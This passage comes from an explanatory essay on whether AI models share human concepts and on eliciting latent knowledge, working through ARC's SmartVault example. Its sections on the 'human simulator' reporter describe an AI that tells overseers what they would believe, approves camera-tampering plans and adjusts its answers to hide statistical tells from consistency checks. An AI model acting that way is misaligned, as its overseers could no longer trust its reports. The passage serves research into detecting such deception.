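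A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. "The diamond is on the pedestal" comes close, because either camera shows it and, if the cameras share nothing else, a glitch in one says nothing about a glitch in the other. Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, but the errors simply add up. In the simplest version of the result,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

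The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, for someone who knows Λ. The right side is the sum of the failure of mediation (the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ) and the two failures of redundancy. If each of these three terms is 0.05 bits, the uncertainty about Λ′ is at most 0.15 bits, about the same as being 98% sure of the answer to a yes/no question.

At face value, this means that if a network's latent state mediates between the cameras, some function of that state must recover the person's redundant concepts. If the person's variables mediate and the network's are redundant, translation works in the other direction too, and the network has no concept that the person couldn't express. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee translation.

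However, the theorem assumes that both observers make the same forecasts. The guard's forecast is 50/50 and the predictor's is 90/10, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the case of a richer model. The redundancy condition also excludes anything that only one part of the observations reveals. A single-frame flicker from one camera is that sort of evidence, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the fact the diamond's owner most needs. Finally, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, and finding it may still be very hard.

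### Do networks converge with one another?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare real networks. They propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

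Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues ask whether the networks agree on which items are similar. They take n pictures with captions. For picture i, a vision model picks out the set Aᵢ of the k pictures whose activations are most similar. For caption i, a language model does the same with captions, giving a set Bᵢ. The *mutual nearest-neighbour* score is the average of

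|Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

If k = 2, and a lighthouse's two nearest neighbours are a pier and a yacht in one model but a pier and a church in the other, the lighthouse's score is ½ because the models share one of the two neighbours.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. They suggest that fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, and that a larger network is more likely to find the best one. They also acknowledge that differences between the senses limit convergence, since touch can convey shape but not colour.

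Later work has weakened the evidence that networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score when the networks have many activations and the sample is small. Deeper networks also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only the agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the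 measures of neighbours and of whole representations also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the surviving agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and two models may agree on them only because nothing closer is available. They kept the same 1,024 pairs as queries but searched for neighbours among 15 million items. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which means the models agreed on less than one neighbour in a hundred, though that is still thousands of times what chance would produce. With more to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement when the pool grew, so the drop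 isn't simply a fault of the measure.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the original trend does continue for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. It too reports much less agreement between vision and language models than between two models of the same kind. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text therefore seem to share broad categories, but there is much less evidence that they share the finer detail.

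Even if strong networks come to resemble one another, as the hypothesis holds, they need not come to resemble people. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks resemble brains and match human judgements of similarity. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions that networks learn from, so some resemblance would be expected anyway. Their argument about size could even imply that strong networks differ from us, because if small networks miss the best representation due to their size, people might miss it too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes inferring a single underlying reality from agreement among networks, and suggests, more modestly, that they share a statistical model of whatever generates their data.

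### Are the neurons readable after all?

Goodfire's researchers have recently disputed the assumption that networks are messy. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the evidence about *neurons*, the individual units within a network's layers. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed this explanation.

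Cammarata thinks most of these mixtures come from ordinary generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. When Cammarata used a better design to retrain the image network containing that neuron, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, with one neuron for cars in general instead of several for different kinds.

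Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen, including how weak an activation can be and still count.

Two follow-up studies support parts of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, though comparing against random text made the test easier. When a neuron was switched off, simulating it from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,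 Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron responds to both the fourth Gospel's author and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and adds "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, if activations can't be negative and using them is penalized, the optimal code gives each latent variable behind the data its own neuron. However, people may not have concepts for those variables.

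Other researchers are less impressed. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His claim is compatible with most neurons having a role people can understand, because knowing what each neuron does isn't the same as understanding how the whole network works.

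Even if every neuron had a clear description, a person could not keep hundreds of thousands of descriptions in mind to explain one word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models by keeping only the strongest activations for each token and measuring how many each model needed to predict almost as well as before. Within each family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

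At face value, the neuron studies are good evidence that large language models consist mostly of parts people can name, which counts against ARC's third kind of mismatch. They are weaker evidence that networks in general converge on human concepts. Human concepts are obviously useful for predicting human writing, which is what language models learn to do, but that reason doesn't apply to a network trained on DNA. The remaining 2 to 4% of neurons are also not negligible, since they number at least 20,000 in a model with more than a million neurons. If such models have unfamiliar concepts, those neurons are a natural place to look, along with neurons that were given the nearest familiar name.

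Tests on ordinary text also don't tell us much about how models behave in unexpected situations. Anticipating that behavior was one of the original aims of interpretability research, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### Symbols inside the activations

Activations can also look stranger than they are. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks store lists and sentences as symbols in slots. In "cats chase dogs", the three words fill the slots of subject, verb and object. The researchers give each word a vector fᵢ and each slot a vector rᵢ, and combine them as

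E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. With simple choices, the letters C and A in that order become [3, 1], while other choices give two numbers that look meaningless, although the structure is the same.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's activations, then replaced the activations with the formula's output. Networks trained to reverse lists of letters still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time, provided that each slot recorded a letter's distance from both ends. Without positions, the formula failed. When slots were defined by a letter's neighbours, the formula had 729 slots instead of 21 and more numbers to adjust, but it performed worse, so its success wasn't just due to having many adjustable numbers. Similar formulas also fitted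 seven language models. In one test, the researchers edited the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

This suggests that networks can learn structures that linguists and logicians have used for centuries, without anyone building them in. But the researchers wanted to know how networks store familiar structure, so they chose tasks that people already describe with symbols and supplied the possible slots themselves. Like a probe, this method wouldn't find an unfamiliar structure.

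### Patterns that people don't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) provides the strongest experimental evidence for divergence, showing that photographs contain useful patterns people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly, so that a trained network mistook each one for something else, and then changed the labels to match the mistakes. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and frogs labelled "ship". A new network trained only on this collection still classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, choosing among ten classes. In a harder version, the false label was always the next class on the list, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn to misclassify normal photographs. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

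Later replies suggest that the patterns behind these results matter less than they first seemed to. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that some alterations fool a network but teach a new network nothing useful, so those alterations exploit flaws in the first network rather than real patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. They regard the patterns as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. If so, the patterns aren't part of a model that strong networks generally come to share.

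People are also slightly sensitive to such patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy altered to make a network classify it as a cat. This makes the patterns somewhat better candidates for concepts people haven't learned than for concepts they can't learn, though no one has shown that people can learn to use them.

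### Physics that physicists can't follow

The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, says that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but hopes that new tools, perhaps based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable pieces. His remarks come from a book excerpt by the journalist Grace Huckins, which MIT Technology Review published on 30 November 2026, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

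Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, doubts that people will be able to fully understand what networks learn, and doesn't see this as a problem. Networks recognise top quarks better than traditional methods do. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities that account for part of a network's success, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz takes this as evidence that networks understand the data in a qualitatively different way, and expects the gap to grow. Schwartz suggests that machines may even have concepts more powerful than symmetry that people will never understand, just as a cat could never learn calculus. Krenn and colleagues argued in the same issue of the journal that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person.

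The gap in performance is weak evidence of alien concepts, because a network could combine hundreds of small, familiar effects, only some of which a few simple quantities would capture. Stronger evidence would be a network that still did better after physicists had kept adding familiar quantities until they stopped helping. The comparison with cats also overlooks notation. Schwartz treats notation as an aid to limited minds, but such aids have let people learn things they couldn't otherwise have kept in their heads.

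David Sutherland, a physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that being able to reproduce a result matters more than being able to interpret the model behind it. Reproducibility is a reasonable standard for trusting a prediction, but it doesn't help anyone work out what to try next.

Been Kim has responded by studying how to teach people what networks know. Newsroom America reports that Kim draws on educational research, including the idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that learners can manage with help but not alone. The AlphaZero study tested this approach with chess puzzles, which have no obvious counterpart in science. A puzzle takes a few minutes and has an answer that a program can mark, while a scientist's hunch may take months to check and may have no known right answer. Scientists also have to justify their conclusions to colleagues, whereas grandmasters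 only have to find good moves.

Medical images are perhaps the closest equivalent, since doctors can practise on pictures for which someone has recorded the answer. Ophthalmologists learned to tell male eyes from female eyes in a similar way, although researchers had first described the differences.

### Long proofs and strange ideas

A result can be hard to follow because it has too many parts or because the parts are unfamiliar. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, illustrates the difference. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified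 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need more than 20 years to finish it. Within days, a 76,000-line version appeared, which would take the same reader just over five weeks. Independent computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), confirmed both versions.

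The second version is more than 200 times shorter, so most of the original length wasn't needed to express the ideas. A patient reader can also check any single step, because the rules of Lean are human ones. People may still not find the ideas natural, since a proof can define a new object that readers can verify but have no feel for. Mathematicians may need years to find out how much of this proof they can explain to each other. But its length alone is no reason to think that it contains unlearnable concepts, just as the use of 286,000 readable neurons for one word is no reason to think that a language model does.

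### Can anyone test for an unlearnable concept?

A description can be too long for a person to learn even if every concept in it is familiar. Suppose an outcome depends on the answers to 20 familiar yes/no questions, and someone fills in a table by choosing one of two outcomes at random for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers. Because the table has no pattern, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the table itself. It contains as much information as about 316,000 random decimal digits, while the record for reciting pi from memory is around 70,000 digits. A network with about 300,000 parameters could store the table, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated.

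Nobody could learn to use this table unaided, though anyone could look up an answer in a printed copy. So whether the table counts as an unlearnable concept depends on which aids are allowed. If people may use any tool, hardly any concept is unlearnable, because they could run the network itself. The definition therefore needs to limit which tools people may use as well as how much time they have.

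Patterns in nature are usually easier to shorten than a random table, but some might be nearly as hard. To prove that one is, we would have to show that it has no short description, and a theorem in computer science rules out any general method for finding the length of the shortest description. Someone may always find a better description later, as happened with the 17-million-line proof. So repeated failures to teach a concept can't prove that it is unlearnable, though a single successful pupil would refute the claim.

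Researchers could test the more limited claim that people with a given background, amount of time and set of tools fail to learn a particular concept. This claim is also closer to what matters in practice, since guards who need ten years to learn a concept can't use it to stop a robbery tonight. Researchers could plant variables of increasing complexity in artificial data, as Jerpelea did with one variable in text, and find the complexity at which people begin to fail. They could then try to teach people a feature taken from a real network, alongside planted variables of similar complexity that people can learn. If people learned the variables but not the feature, even after several kinds of teaching, poor teaching would be a less likely explanation. The researchers would also need to show that the network predicts worse when they replace the feature with the nearest human concept. Otherwise,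 people might be failing to learn something that doesn't matter for prediction.

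## Why does a richer model make it hard to get truthful answers?

Even if people share a network's concepts, or can learn them, asking the network what it has found could fail to get a truthful answer. Christiano and colleagues wrote their 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, to explain why. They call the vault with the diamond the SmartVault. The building is full of sensors and machinery. People don't know how to work the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system does it for them. The system considers many sequences of actions, uses the predictor to forecast what the camera would show after each, and carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

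The search makes this dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. A randomly chosen plan would almost never do this, but a search for plans that look good could easily find one that does. Before approving a plan, people would want to ask whether the diamond would really still be there. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to answer such questions according to what the predictor's latent state implies.

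The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, a component that answers questions using the predictor's activations, on questions people can answer. A weak AI could run the machinery to produce examples in which people can follow everything that happens and easily spot any tampering. Ideally, the reporter will then also answer correctly when people can't follow events.

### Two reporters for one predictor

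Christiano and colleagues test this method on an imaginary case in which the predictor and the person both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. A reasoner who observes some of the variables can use these tables to calculate the probabilities of the rest.

Take a person whose net has two variables, whether the diamond is on the pedestal and whether the picture looks normal, which means that it shows the diamond and no sign of tampering. The person thinks that 10% of plans lose the diamond, and that the picture still looks normal in 9% of those cases. If the diamond is there, the picture always looks normal. After a normal picture, the person's probability that the diamond is there is

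0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.09) = 0.9 / 0.909 ≈ 99%.

The predictor's net has the same numbers and one more variable, a pattern of memory reads in the plan. The person can see the pattern in the log but thinks it is routine. In fact it corrupts neighbouring memory and can freeze the camera's picture. Suppose the pattern comes with one in 100 of the fakes that look normal, but with only one genuine picture in 330,000. The predictor has no way of detecting the other 99 fakes. When the pattern comes with a normal picture, the predictor's probability that the diamond is there is

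(0.9 / 330,000) / (0.9 / 330,000 + 0.009 / 100) ≈ 3%.

Write z for the predictor's latent state and v(z) for the pictures and actions that can be recovered from it. Two different functions of z could serve as the reporter:

- The *direct translator* gives P_predictor(diamond there | z).
- The *human simulator* gives P_person(diamond there | v(z)).

| Case | People's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
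|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | there | 99% | 99% |
| Thief walks out with the diamond | gone | 0% | 0% |
| Clumsy fake that people notice | gone | 0% | 0% |
| Undetectable fake, with the memory pattern | not in training | 3% | 99% |

On a quiet night, both reporters have a log loss of about 0.014 bits, and in the other two training cases both have a loss of zero. The training loss is therefore practically no help in choosing between them, although the two reporters give opposite answers in the case that matters.

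The human simulator exists whenever the predictor has a richer model, because it only has to apply the function g from that definition. This function turns the predictor's state into the guard's view, including the guard's mistakes. The direct translator also answers in the guard's terms, but it uses the predictor's probabilities.

Adding the undetectable fake to the training data would make things worse. People would label it "there", so the direct translator would lose −log₂ 0.03 ≈ 5.1 bits and the human simulator only about 0.014. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it gets the most reward possible under every change to its environment. If people's mistakes in training follow a pattern that can be learned, every robustly capable agent will copy the evaluator, including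 the mistakes. Mistakes that are pure noise need not have this effect.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because they think people can make them rare. For example, training could penalise only answers that people confidently judge to be wrong, and AI systems could point out possible mistakes in those judgments. A few errors would also do little harm if something else in training favoured the direct translator. Suppose training adds one unit of loss for every bit in a reporter's description, and the direct translator's description is 1,000 bits shorter. About 200 wrong labels like the one above would then be needed to cancel that advantage.

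### Can better labels separate them?

A person can stage the tampering to produce labels that onlookers couldn't supply. The camera's software may have a hundred weaknesses, and that person knows which one they used. An onlooker who thinks of only a few others will be fooled, and a reporter that simulates the onlooker will give the same wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a person who patiently checks all hundred would pass every such test, then fail when a plan exploits physics that no person understands. The staged robberies with a radio tag, described earlier for training a probe, have the same limit.

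People could also use AI assistants to learn more before they label anything. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. A network that explains why each protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train than one that only predicts the shapes. They want a method that requires few resources beyond those the original system needs, since otherwise developers would be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, the assistants might not learn as much as the predictor has.

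More speculatively, people could adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best and use it to label the cases. But that net might have no variable for "diamond", and people would then have to work out how to translate the net into their own terms, which was the original problem.

### Penalising the human simulator

If both reporters fit the labels, something else in training has to favour the direct translator. The simplest proposal is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. For a small predictor, this penalty should favour the translator. As the predictor's model grows, though, translation may take more steps, for example from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects. The human simulator doesn't need to become more complex, because the person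 it simulates hasn't changed.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. Their predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in that world see only how many cells are alive in each large block. These people think in terms of objects, such as one that has five cells and moves diagonally. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The pattern takes up to 100 bits for an object that fills a 10 × 10 square, and up to a million bits for one that fills a 1,000 × 1,000 square. The people's description, such as "moves diagonally", stays the same length. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator.

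The comparison may be even less favourable in practice, because a predictor that forecasts what people do already contains a model of them. A reporter could use that model instead of building its own. This seems especially likely in language models, which learn from human writing.

A second proposal is to penalise computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to work through the evidence again as a person would. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, even looking up the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person. The penalty would favour the direct translator only if the training cases required very difficult reasoning from the person's point of view but the direct translator could still answer them quickly. An encrypted message would not help, since it might be too hard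 for both. Christiano and colleagues consider this proposal more hopeful than penalising complexity and don't rule out that a clever choice of training cases could make it work.

Training can also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. Suppose the predictor works through a robbery in time order, computing the theft first and only later that the fake screen will rip and reveal it. A direct translator can answer from the early variables, but a human simulator needs the later ones to determine whether people will find out.

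The counterexample reverses that order. A careful thief first makes sure the camera can't reveal anything, and only then decides whether to take the diamond. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief could still take it. The fastest reporter would stop there and answer "safe". The predictor's size matters too, because if each further variable takes a lot of computation, it is worth searching hard for a reason to stop early, and "people will believe it anyway" is often such a reason.

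A fourth proposal is to penalise reporters during training if they work with many predictors, since a direct translator works with only one, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces pictures. However, a human simulator could check a few details of the predictor and give nonsense answers if they aren't as expected, so that it too works with only one. The check adds little complexity if the predictor is enormous but simple to describe, like a few laws of physics applied to a vast number of atoms.

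### Catching inconsistent answers

Odd patterns across many answers can also reveal a human simulator. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, people think that a set of plans has a 1% chance of saving the diamond and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera, so they expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time. Some plans have a feature X that people can see but don't understand. X raises the true chance of tampering to 49%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time when X is present.

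A human simulator has to explain these normal pictures using the person's beliefs, which make a rescue and tampering equally likely. Across all plans with X, it reports a rescue in about 25% of cases and tampering in about 25%. It almost never reports both, since either is enough to explain the picture, but if the two events were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a rescue in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the two are independent. People who looked at thousands of answers could notice the difference without knowing what X does.

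To avoid detection, a human simulator could find where the person's model makes bad forecasts and adjust its answers to hide the odd patterns. It might not need to run the predictor many times to find these errors. If the person's model has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹²N, a model of size 2N might find enough of them. If compute is proportional to size, running that smaller model 1,000 times would take 2,000N units of compute, or one 500-millionth of a single pass through the predictor.

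This counterexample is weaker than the one about complexity. A model only twice the size of the person's might miss most of the errors that the predictor would reveal, and the adjustments would have to pass checks that the reporter can't predict. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". But defeating it would require a consistency check that is easiest to pass by answering honestly, and nobody has specified one.

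### Proposals from the prize competition

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most of the proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered.

Several proposals rewarded reporters whose answers change with the predictor's latent state. Two situations can produce the same pictures, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator answers the same way in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice. In the example above, a person gives a 99% chance that the diamond is there. The reporter could look at two meaningless digits of some activation, answer "gone" if they are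 00, and answer "there" otherwise. Its answers would vary with the state and match the person's probabilities, but would have nothing to do with the diamond. This reporter would need barely more computation than a plain human simulator, so it would also need less than a direct translator whenever simulation takes much less computation than translation.

Variation is therefore not enough, and other proposals required the answers to be useful. For example, a second network might have to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the answers. A reporter could meet this requirement by using its answers as a code. If people can't check what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can encode any information in its answers about it. ARC gave prizes to proposals that made such codes difficult, because defeating those proposals required a further pessimistic assumption.

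Another idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. In a series of robberies, the fake screen might go up in one second, then half a second, halving each time until the tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and falls between two frames of the video. A human simulator's answer would abruptly switch from "gone" to "there", while a direct translator's would stay "gone". But the predictor might store its model as something like sentences, where a small change to the activations, such as adding "not", can greatly change the world being described. A direct translator's answers would then change suddenly too.

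A more gradual approach starts with a predictor so small that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. The predictor then grows in small steps, and training penalises large changes to the reporter at each step. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The approach could fail if the predictor acquires a new way of predicting as it grows, such as tracking objects as well as cells in the Game of Life. Even if the new method has little influence at first, the reporter has to handle it. If translating it is harder than simulating a person, the reporter may end up partly translating and partly simulating a person.

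Researchers also proposed training the reporter on the judgements of better and better evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a language model learns to answer under many levels of oversight and is then asked for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had objected to the earlier proposals that a reporter might learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than any in training, but still not good enough to notice every kind of tampering. If the training data include each evaluator's level, the reporter might instead behave unpredictably when given a level that never appeared in training.

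### If translation is cheap

The problem, as ARC poses it, requires the predictor to represent a fact that people haven't observed, because otherwise the human simulator would give the right answers. It also requires the predictor's ontology to be hard to translate into human terms. Nearly all the counterexamples to the penalties depend on this second condition.

The small example with the memory reads satisfies only the first condition. The predictor's net is the person's net with one extra variable, and both have a variable for the diamond. Friedl and colleagues study the general form of this situation, assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables. They define an honest answer as the value that the system's own model makes most probable. For the undetectable fake, the honest answer would be "gone", even in the 3% of cases where that is false.

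Even with shared variables, the paper proves that correct feedback during training is not enough. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one elsewhere, a training method with no preference among robustly capable agents may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. In the paper's example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. The engineer may be right about every training example and still miss a subtle bug later.

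The word "impossibility" in the title is a little strong, because the result rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely. The result also doesn't apply to methods that favor some capable agents over others, as the penalties are meant to. Those penalties are much more likely to work when translation is easy. In the easiest case, a single neuron represents whether the diamond is there, and people can read it directly.

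According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the cases that people understand can settle which translation is right if those cases are varied enough and the right translation is a weighted sum of the predictor's features. Suppose feature p is 1 when the picture shows the diamond, and feature d is 1 when the diamond is there. On quiet nights p and d are equal, so the labels fit both. A single fake that people can spot, with p = 1, d = 0 and the label "gone", rules out p.

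But suppose the predictor also has a feature b for whether a person would *believe* that the diamond is there. In every case that people judge correctly, b equals d, so their correct labels can't distinguish the two features. A simple translation makes it easier to find candidates for the truth, but people may still need another way to choose between "the diamond is there" and "people will think the diamond is there". They could use independent evidence, such as a radio tag, or check how each feature affects the predictor's forecasts.

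Christiano and colleagues want answers only to questions that people already understand, a goal they call *narrow* elicitation. They don't require the system to explain new concepts, and would accept "something you can't understand happened" as an explanation of how the diamond disappeared. Unfamiliar or unlearnable concepts matter here only because the predictor may use them to represent an unobserved fact, such as the theft, which makes the fact harder to extract.

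### Are the assumptions fair?

One objection is that a representation isn't by itself a belief. To forecast a robbery, the predictor may represent what the thief expects and what a guard will think, as well as what actually happens. If the thief was right in every training case, a reporter that reads the thief's expectations would give the same answers in training as a direct translator. The predictor might also have no explicit representation of the diamond. The reporter would then have to infer the diamond's location from other things, and might fill the gaps with plausible guesses.

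Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. If a predictor knows a fact, some feature of its computation should reliably track that fact and improve its forecasts. These signs help with the thief's expectations, because changing the predictor's representation of them should change its forecast of what the thief does next but not its forecast of what is behind the screen. Friedl and colleagues avoid the philosophical dispute by treating a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. There do seem to be wrong reporters besides the human simulator, as the objection says, but this makes truthful answers harder to get and doesn't suggest that the problem is unreal.

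If the trouble is that translating the predictor's concepts into human ones takes a lot of work, developers could try to train the predictor to use human concepts from the start, for example by rewarding networks whose internal variables people easily recognise. The main objection is that the most accurate predictor may use other concepts, so developers who imposed human ones would fall behind those who didn't. How much accuracy would be lost is an empirical question. The recent neuron studies suggest that the loss might be small for language models, but there is less reason to expect that for networks trained on DNA or proteins.

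*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design of this kind. One component has to state the latent variables behind a prediction as sentences, and another assigns probabilities to them. Training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. According to the paper, the problem is "not fully resolved", because the network's other internal representations might contain beliefs that no sentence in the system can express. Even a fully shared ontology would remove only the second condition, and the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe would remain.

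No large network is a Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to be much messier. They use Bayes nets as a test case because a method that is supposed to work however a network reasons should at least work for one that reasons this simply. They also doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to train. This is a good argument against any claim to have a guaranteed method. But a counterexample only has to be possible, so even a long list of them is weak evidence of how often a method would fail in practice. For practical use, they suggest training many reporters with different penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. That could work even if most of the reporters were human simulators.

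Christiano and colleagues also say they are very uncertain whether ontology mismatch accounts for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their report, calls learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's the "core difficulty", but the report itself also describes a second one. A predictor might itself train new models or search for plans while it runs, and each of these inner processes could acquire knowledge that the reporter misses. Christiano put the chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

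## How well do present methods recover what a model knows?

Since 2022, researchers have tried to extract unstated knowledge from real language models. In most tests, they arrange for a model to know something that its answers don't reveal, then measure how much of it a method can recover.

### Truth without labels

The best-known early method hardly uses labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that whatever a network encodes about truth should be consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The network processes both versions. A linear probe then turns each version's activations into a probability that this version is true. Call these probabilities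 p⁺ and p⁻. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the second term adds a penalty when the smaller probability is above zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

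Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Taking the answer the model rated more likely, after correcting for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and an ordinary probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes", so the researchers used labels during evaluation to choose the end that gave the higher accuracy.

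They also put some wrongly answered questions before the real one, to see whether the model would then answer wrongly too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed about the same (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This is the result closest to eliciting latent knowledge, but it comes from a single model, because the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the others.

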